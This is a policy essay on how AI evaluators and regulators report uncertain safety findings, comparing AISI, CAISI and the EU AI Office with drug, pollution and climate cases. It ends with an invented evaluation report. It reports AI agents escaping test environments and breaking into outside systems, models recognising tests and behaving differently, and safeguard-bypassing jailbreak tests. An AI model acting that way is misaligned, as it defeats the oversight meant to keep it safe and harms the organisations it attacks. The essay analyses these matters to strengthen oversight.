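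In one of the reviewed studies, telling people that more experts agreed about an environmental policy increased support among those who trusted scientists and reduced it among those who did not, possibly because near-unanimity looked like collusion. A joint statement by all ten members of the international network of AI evaluators might therefore persuade most people but make the most suspicious even more so.

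For the gravest AI risks, the only uncertainty evaluators can report is often disagreement among experts, which is the kind people like least. Suppose half of an expert panel puts the chance of a disaster at 0.5% and the other half puts it at 20%. It would be more honest to report both estimates, explain what evidence divides the experts and say what they agree on. Reporting "between 0.5% and 20%" would look like measurement error and would probably be better received, but it would hide that nobody on the panel believes the middle of the range.

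### Candour about a vaccine's drawbacks

Candour can increase trust in an official and still have disadvantages for them. In the experiments reported in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues had more than 13,000 people, half of them Danish and half American, read about a hypothetical vaccine. Some descriptions gave specifics, including drawbacks such as the vaccine being less effective or less safe than a flu vaccine. Others offered vague reassurance, for instance that the side effects were "acceptable".

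In an experiment by Petersen and colleagues, specific bad news about a vaccine made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance also reduced willingness, and it encouraged conspiracy beliefs, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, read the results as showing that openness about drawbacks reduced willingness barely more than vagueness did. They also point out that the experiment varied how open the message was, not how uncertain the evidence was. The two differ because an official can be fully open about a drawback that is certain.

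Michael Bang Petersen said that openness "ensures long-term trust", but the experiments measured only what people said soon after reading one text. If he is right, openness helps an agency that needs people to believe it next year more than it helps a health minister who needs people vaccinated this month. AISI is more like the agency, since it has nothing to sell. CAISI's position is harder because its job includes spreading American AI, and a frank report on an American model could make customers hesitate.

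In a British trial in April 2021, researchers randomly assigned 2,928 adults to different messages about Covid vaccines, according to The Communication Initiative. One message was adapted from the National Health Service's website and written to persuade. Another set out the benefits, the risks and the quality of the evidence. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people found the balanced message no less trustworthy, and that those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

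### After the first estimate proves wrong

Most of these studies stop before participants learn whether the official was right, which favours the confident official. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) did tell participants. In November 2020 they asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective, and the other that it was between 50% and 70% effective. The two groups trusted the representative equally. Both then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

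Trust fell in both groups, but further among people who had heard the confident version. By the end, a random person who had heard the range had about a 60% chance of trusting the representative more than a random person who had heard the confident version. This was so even though the true figure fell outside the range. But the confident representative had also promised that restrictions would end, while the cautious one said only that they might, so people may have been reacting to the broken promise.

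Stedtnitz and colleagues removed that problem by giving 2,165 people the same estimates and adding a range for some of them. The range did not reduce willingness to be vaccinated. When a later update put the vaccine's effectiveness at the bottom of the range, people who had seen the range stayed more willing than those who had not. The benefit was similar, but not quite statistically significant, when the reported rate of side effects rose from 2 to 6 in 10,000. People who also read an explanation of the uncertainty, including that side effects might appear later, rated the vaccine slightly less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

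People answered only a few demographic questions between seeing the estimate and the update, so they could easily remember the range. After several months, they might remember only that the government had changed its mind. The study also did not measure trust in the government. Still, both experiments support stating the uncertainty at the start. AI evaluators have more reason than most to do so, because somebody will probably find a new jailbreak within months of a model's release. That would contradict a verdict of "safe" but not a finding that 300 attempts had failed.

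### Probabilities or plain advice

Weather researchers have tested whether people act better when someone simply tells them what to do. In "Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error" (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked volunteers to play the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night the manager could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if they froze. Some volunteers saw only a forecast temperature, some also received advice on whether to salt, and some saw the probability of freezing.

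Volunteers given probabilities trusted the forecast more and made better decisions overall, salting roads more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not. Stedtnitz and colleagues also cite this result.

Probabilities are also useful to people with different stakes, as Richard Jeffrey argued about the polio vaccine. If the chance of ice is 30%, a town should salt its roads if ice would cost it six times as much as the salt, but not if ice would cost it only twice as much.

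The comparison with AI is limited. The volunteers knew their costs and saw the result each night, so they could learn whether to believe the forecasts. A minister sees only a handful of major model releases a year and may see no disasters. Nobody can check a forecaster's 2% estimate against events that have never happened. Probabilities of a jailbreak or a successful break-in are more like weather forecasts, because testers can measure them repeatedly.

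### Experiments on AI risk

No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to a government finding about an AI model with and without its uncertainty. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of American opinion, noted that researchers had neglected the link between how risky people think AI is and how much they trust those who govern it. Two papers from 2026 come close to the question but don't answer it.

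*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about using chatbots for health information. Among 500 people, those who saw a structured warning rated their trust in chatbots at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who did not. This is a moderate effect, but it is on trust in the subject of the warning, not in its source. Since chatbots do make medical mistakes, lower trust may mean that the warning worked. Likewise, an evaluator that reports a weak safeguard should expect people to trust the model less, which is different from trusting the evaluator less.

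*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk. Their median estimate of the risk to humanity's existence if developers build advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% to 70% during the event. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, so their initial estimate is weak evidence of what the public believes. But the 20-point rise in one evening suggests that many people are not firmly committed to such estimates.

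AISI could start to fill this gap with little effort. The BBC experiment needed only one altered sentence and about a day's worth of readers. AISI could show visitors to its website different versions of its next summary, then ask what they thought the result meant and how much they trusted it.

### Ministers, false alarms and hostile campaigns

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public who read a short text and had nothing at stake. A minister who has to decide within days can question the experts, but must also defend the decision afterwards. The minister can share the blame with an official body that plainly said "safe", but not with one that gave a range. Ministers might therefore trust a careful evaluator more and still prefer to work with a less careful one, and surveys of trust would miss that preference.

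Ministers may also lack the technical background to interpret a finding. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which discusses structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, recommends telling them that a harm has a 10% chance of happening rather than a 90% chance of not happening, because the second wording may encourage risk-taking. This recommendation draws on behavioural economics and was not tested on ministers. Choosing the more alarming wording also pushes ministers towards caution, which is a risk management decision. Evaluators could instead print both figures, which would add one line.

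"The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making" (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the effect of repeated false alarms, again using decisions about salting icy roads. The experiment varied how often advice to salt proved unnecessary. People made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high, but also when it was very low, and lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the advice included the probability of freezing, people followed it more often and made better decisions. But salting roads unnecessarily for a night is a mild false alarm. Withdrawing a popular AI model over a danger that never appears would anger millions of customers, and stating a probability might not calm them.

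The experiments also leave out opponents who exploit an admission of doubt. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a post about the sea level study, describes how a few scientists helped delay public concern about global warming by calling the science too uncertain to act on. Gustafson and Rice's review includes two American experiments, with about 2,900 people in total, in which claims of scientific disagreement about the climate made scientists seem less certain. Warning people about such tactics beforehand removed the effect. But those people saw only one misleading message, shortly after the warning, whereas a company selling a model could repeat an evaluator's caveats for months and leave out the finding.

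## Who tests, who decides and who may publish: the cases compared

Evaluators seem to lose little trust by admitting uncertainty, but careful wording doesn't help if a minister can withhold the report or dismiss the people who wrote it. The table below compares who held those powers in each case. It also includes the EU's AI Act, which gives one body powers that Britain and America divide or lack.

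| Case | Who tests | Who decides | Criteria fixed in advance? | Dissent published? | Who could stop publication | Who could dismiss the experts | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Its own staff | Companies on release, ministers on policy | No | None known | Ministers, and perhaps companies through access terms | Ministers | Taxpayers |
| CAISI and the Anthropic order | CAISI, though Amazon's research prompted the order | White House and Commerce Department | No | No | The administration | The White House | Taxpayers |
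| Aducanumab | Biogen ran the trials, FDA staff reviewed them | FDA officials | Yes, then changed | Yes | The FDA, if it had rejected the drug | The FDA | Biogen for the trials, fees and taxes for the review |
| Covid vaccines, 2020 | Companies ran the trials, FDA staff reviewed them | FDA officials | Yes | Yes, in open votes | The White House, for a few weeks | The FDA and the health secretary | Companies and taxpayers |
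| US limits on fine particles | Outside researchers, with EPA staff reviewing | EPA administrator | No, but a duty to explain | Yes | Nobody, for the committee's advice | The administrator | Mostly taxpayers |
| Glyphosate | Manufacturers and outside researchers | EPA, EU and national authorities | Yes, but the EPA broke its guidelines | In part | Manufacturers, for their own studies | Each agency | Manufacturers for their studies, governments for IARC |
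| IPCC | Nobody; volunteers assess published research | Governments | Vocabulary only | In part | Governments, for the summary | No single government | Governments; authors work unpaid |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and experts it chooses | European Commission | In part | No rule requires it | The Commission | The Commission, on set grounds | Taxpayers |

These cases show how officials got around the protections that failed, but not how often protections work, since most of the cases are well known because something went wrong.

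### Which protections held

Publishing evidence and dissent has the best record, although it rarely changed the decision at hand. The FDA approved aducanumab despite its statistician's public objections, and Wheeler kept the limit on particles at 12 despite the advice of Frey's panel. But publication let hospitals and insurers read the case against aducanumab before deciding whether to pay for it, and it gave the next EPA committee a detailed alternative to start from.

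In 2020, the FDA kept to the criteria it had set in advance for COVID-19 vaccines. It had published them, nine companies had promised not to apply early, and a committee discussed them in public. The president wanted a vaccine before the election, but he would have had to overcome all three obstacles to get one.

Courts also enforced legal duties to explain a decision, but slowly. They took almost two and a half years to reject the EPA's 2006 limit on particles, and nine months to block Kennedy's changes to the vaccine panel. If a ruling took nine months, a newer AI model would probably have replaced the one in dispute.

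Officials often got around a protection by changing the question. When the trials did not convincingly show that aducanumab helped patients, the FDA asked whether it cleared amyloid. When the National Academies confirmed that greenhouse gases do harm, the EPA argued that the law did not let it act on global climate change. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump had signed an order for a calmer process. Criteria set in advance for AI should therefore require a minister who wants to decide on different grounds to publish them and let the same experts comment before deciding, or within two weeks in an emergency.

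None of the protections stopped officials from replacing the experts. Regan dismissed the whole air quality committee, as did Trump's EPA, Kennedy removed all 17 members of the vaccine panel, and the White House removed CAISI's director after four days. The IPCC is better protected because no single government controls its authors, but the need for consensus lets a few governments delay its reports.

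The power to dismiss or silence experts seems to have mattered more than who paid them. Biogen paid for its own trials, but the public learned that one had failed. Taxpayers fund CAISI, but its reports on American models stayed private. The gap between the results of company tests and published tests of glyphosate suggests that funding may matter more when evidence is being produced.

### What makes AI harder

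AI evaluators have days or weeks for each model, whereas the FDA has months for each drug and the IPCC has years for each report. According to Narayan, the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate it would quadruple during a ten-month drug review. Evaluators don't have time to convene a committee on each model, but a committee could set criteria a few times a year that testers would then apply within days.

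AISI's access is also less secure than the FDA's. Biogen had to give the FDA its data before it could sell aducanumab, while AISI depends on companies' goodwill. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) also warns that Britain may lose access to the most advanced systems altogether. The June order against Anthropic makes that plausible.

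Frey's dismissed panel could continue its work using public studies, but outsiders cannot check an AI evaluator's most sensitive results this way. A few outside experts with security clearance could read the full results and publish only whether, and how strongly, they agree with the conclusions. This is weaker than open criticism, but it would make an altered finding harder to hide.

Evaluators have no useful record of past disasters from which to estimate probabilities. Even if AI models had caused no catastrophe in the three years since AISI opened, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one a year (by the rule of three). This also assumes that the risk stayed constant while the models improved enormously. Criteria should therefore refer to results that testers can measure, such as how often a model breaks into a network, and ministers should decide which results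 are too dangerous.

AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, as some cars have, whereas drugs and soot do not. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and fully limited pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A similar check for AI would examine how models behave in ordinary use, so a law on access should cover companies' records of that use as well as the models themselves.

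### The EU design: one body that tests, restricts and fines

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has sole power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Companies can release a model without the Commission's approval, whereas drug makers need the FDA's approval before selling a drug.

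On 1 June, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 outside experts to advise the AI Office. The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert". Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) says the panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. This threshold is fixed in advance, but crossing it triggers extra duties for the developer, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, rather than a ban.

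The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. An alert needs a majority of all members, or 31 votes out of 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to act or close the alert, starting once it has received any extra information it asks for. An expert with the support of a third of the panel can also ask the AI Office to demand documents from a company.

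Panel members have better protection than the EPA's advisers. They may not work for an AI company or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. The regulation lets the Commission end the membership of experts who resign or break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but gives it no general power to dismiss the panel. However, terms last only two years and the Commission decides whom to reappoint, so it could replace its critics when their terms end.

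The rules on alerts are weaker. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. The regulation lists the panel's opinions and recommendations among the documents to be published, but not its alerts. Even the opinions and recommendations can stay secret to protect the "strategic interests of the Union", a phrase broad enough to cover information that is merely embarrassing. The Commission pays experts for tasks that the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative do it unpaid. Requiring the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing each alert, leaving out dangerous details, would fix the worst of these problems with little extra work.

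The AI Office first used its new powers over two incidents from summer 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these insufficient and sent formal requests. Members of the scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

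*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The European Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk. That argument seems stronger if the company sold the model in the EU, at the time or later, than if it never released the model. If the exemption applies, the AI Office will have strong powers over finished models but little power over testing, which is when these models did harm.

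Combining testing and enforcement avoids the British problem, where an evaluator that finds a danger must rely on others to act. The National Research Council's 1983 committee did not insist on separate institutions. But the Commission also wants investment in European AI, and it may have to weigh a fine on an American company against a trade dispute with Washington. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules that let companies see the file and answer preliminary findings. These rules protect companies from careless penalties, but they don't help members of the public who think the Commission has been too lenient.

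The AI Office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### A British regulator separate from AISI

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government has no legal right to test models before release, companies have no duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's July proposal for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release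 and intervene when harm appears. ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make AISI the regulator.

The separate regulator looks like the better choice. Company engineers will speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them, and AISI could keep reporting findings without having to defend penalties based on them. But a regulator could ignore AISI as easily as ministers can, so separation alone would leave the gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute complains about. The law should require the regulator to answer each serious AISI finding within, say, 14 days, and to publish its reasons if it does nothing. The Clean Air Act gives the EPA a similar duty.

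The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* sets out the case for waiting. The science is young, so Parliament could leave a new regulator to a later bill and perhaps give ministers interim powers. Rules written too early may well measure the wrong things. But interim powers without published criteria would let a British minister act much as Lutnick did in June, on evidence that nobody outside the government could check. If Parliament grants such powers, it should set an expiry date and require ministers to publish criteria before using the powers.

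A British law would also have limited reach because, as the committee notes, American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might delay the model's release there, and the US government could forbid the company to hand the model over. The power would be most useful against a company that wants British customers and has no strong reason to refuse.

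Narayan (2026) told the committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said senior officials had admitted that it still had not decided how or when to act (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

### Outside assessors for the American benchmark

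Trump's June order created a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch errors. It recommends that the Pentagon bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

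This would help with honest mistakes, such as a badly scored test. It would help much less against political pressure, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of these centres. An assessor that relies on the Pentagon for next year's budget may hesitate to say that the NSA has moved its threshold. Assessors could also send their conclusions to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material and don't work for the president.

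The Federation concedes that another layer adds time and cost. Government access under the order lasts at most 30 days, so assessors should check the benchmark between releases and re-score only a sample of results during each release.

The Federation's other proposal is easier. The order lets "trusted partners" use a powerful model early but sets no public criteria for choosing them. The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what the organisations do. Publishing them would reveal no test questions, and an excluded hospital or power company could find out why it was excluded.

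### A legal basis for CAISI

CAISI's responsibilities have no basis in statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would provide one and raise the centre's funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST. CAISI would then license private auditors of AI models. Developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

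A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and perhaps easier to recruit for. It would not necessarily make the centre independent, since a statute did not protect the members of the air quality committee. Transformer notes that the smaller bill would in effect let CAISI continue what it already does, which for now includes keeping its results on American models private. A duty to publish would matter more than the extra money. Congress could require a summary within 30 days of a model's release, with dangerous details in a classified annex, and require the administration to tell the relevant committees whenever it withholds a summary.

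Another proposal would make testing by CAISI compulsory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release one if the centre missed its deadline. The number of models tested would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity. Suppose companies release 40 frontier models a year, each takes a team three weeks to test, and CAISI has two teams. CAISI could test 34, and the other six would be released untested.

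Making every model wait until CAISI had finished testing would have the opposite fault, because a hostile White House could block a company by leaving CAISI short of staff. A fairer rule would start the deadline only when the company had given CAISI full access. If CAISI missed the deadline, the company could release the model but would have to tell customers that the government had not finished testing it.

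### Delay, staff and attackers

Delay hurts defenders, who use the same models as attackers. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every five months, customers who wait 30 days miss an improvement of about 15%. That loss is modest for most customers, and much of the testing can overlap with the company's own checks. Withdrawing a model that people already rely on does more damage, as the June order did when it cut off cyber defenders in allied countries. This is a reason to test before release rather than act suddenly afterwards.

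Losing technical staff is a more serious danger. The Commons committee says AISI's work has depended on its access to talent, and that the government must protect this access. Researchers who joined to study models may leave if they spend their time preparing legal cases, which is another reason to give enforcement to a separate regulator. That regulator would still compete with AISI for the same few people, but it could borrow AISI staff for a few months at a time and hire its own lawyers and investigators. Strict conflict-of-interest rules, like those for the EU panel, also reduce the number of eligible experts, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Excluding people who currently have contracts with AI companies is easier to justify than excluding everyone who has ever had one.

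More outside testing could help attackers if evaluators publish too much or have material stolen. Summaries without prompts or working code should reveal little that criminals can use. Theft is harder to guard against if several bodies hold copies of an unreleased model. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not prevent outside evaluation, and proposes shared definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Black-box testers can only send requests and read the answers, while white-box testers can examine the model's internal workings. Many tests of cyber ability and safeguards need only black-box access, which the company can provide while keeping the model on its own computers.

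### A specimen report

The model, the company and the results below are invented. The minister published the criteria three months before the tests, after an open meeting with outside experts.

**Heron 4, by Calder Systems: report to the minister.** Five of the seven testers find that Heron 4 has crossed both lines in your published criteria, which call for release only to vetted customers until Calder improves the safeguards. A model crosses the first line if testers are 95% confident that, with its safeguards off, it can take over the hardened test network in more than half of attempts. Heron 4 succeeded in 11 of 12, which puts its true success rate above 66% with 95% confidence, though the network had no human defenders. Confidence in this finding is high. A model crosses the second line if testers find, within 100 hours, a technique that gets past its safeguards on more than 10% of the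 harmful cyber requests they try. After 41 hours, they found one that worked on 27 of 150 different requests, or 18% (95% interval 13% to 25%). Confidence in this finding is medium because grading the answers takes judgement. Two testers would not count 12 of the 27 answers, because each left out a necessary step. On their count the technique worked on exactly 10% of requests, and Heron 4 has not crossed the second line. However, 18% could be too low, because Heron 4 mentioned a possible test in 70% of conversations and may refuse more often when it suspects one. Outsiders are likely (66–100%) to find an equally good technique within three months, as they did for seven of the last eight models. There is no reliable probability for a serious attack. Six advisers gave estimates from 1% to 20% for the first year, and disagree mainly about how many criminals could use the model's help. If Heron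 4 is released as planned, criminals could use it until Calder noticed and blocked them. If it is released only to vetted customers, others would wait about a month, by Calder's estimate, and small firms could not use it to find their own security flaws. Vetting might also miss a criminal. If it is delayed for everyone, hospitals and power companies would also lose a tool for defending themselves. You have to judge how much worse an attack would be than a needless restriction. If restricting the model would prevent an attack, the advisers' lowest estimate justifies doing so only if an attack would be more than 99 times as bad, and the highest if it would be more than four times as bad. After Calder's repair, testers will repeat the safeguard test and spend another 100 hours looking for new techniques. If none works on more than seven of 150 new requests, they will advise that Heron 4 no longer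 crosses the second line. This report expires in three months, or sooner if Calder changes the model's tools or safeguards. It will appear online in seven days, whatever you decide, but only you, the National Cyber Security Centre and Calder have details of the technique.

The testers give the minister a yes or no on whether Heron 4 crossed a line that the minister had drawn, which is a question they can answer. The minister can still choose a different option and publish the reasons. The minister can also follow up on the dissent before deciding by having another expert grade the 12 answers that the second result depends on, which could be done in a day.

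The 10% line has no more scientific basis than the FDA's 50% bar for vaccines, and a company that knows the line may train its model to stay just below it. Testers can make this harder by keeping the requests secret and replacing them for each model. Because a newspaper may quote only the first sentence of the report, the testers say in that sentence that they were split.
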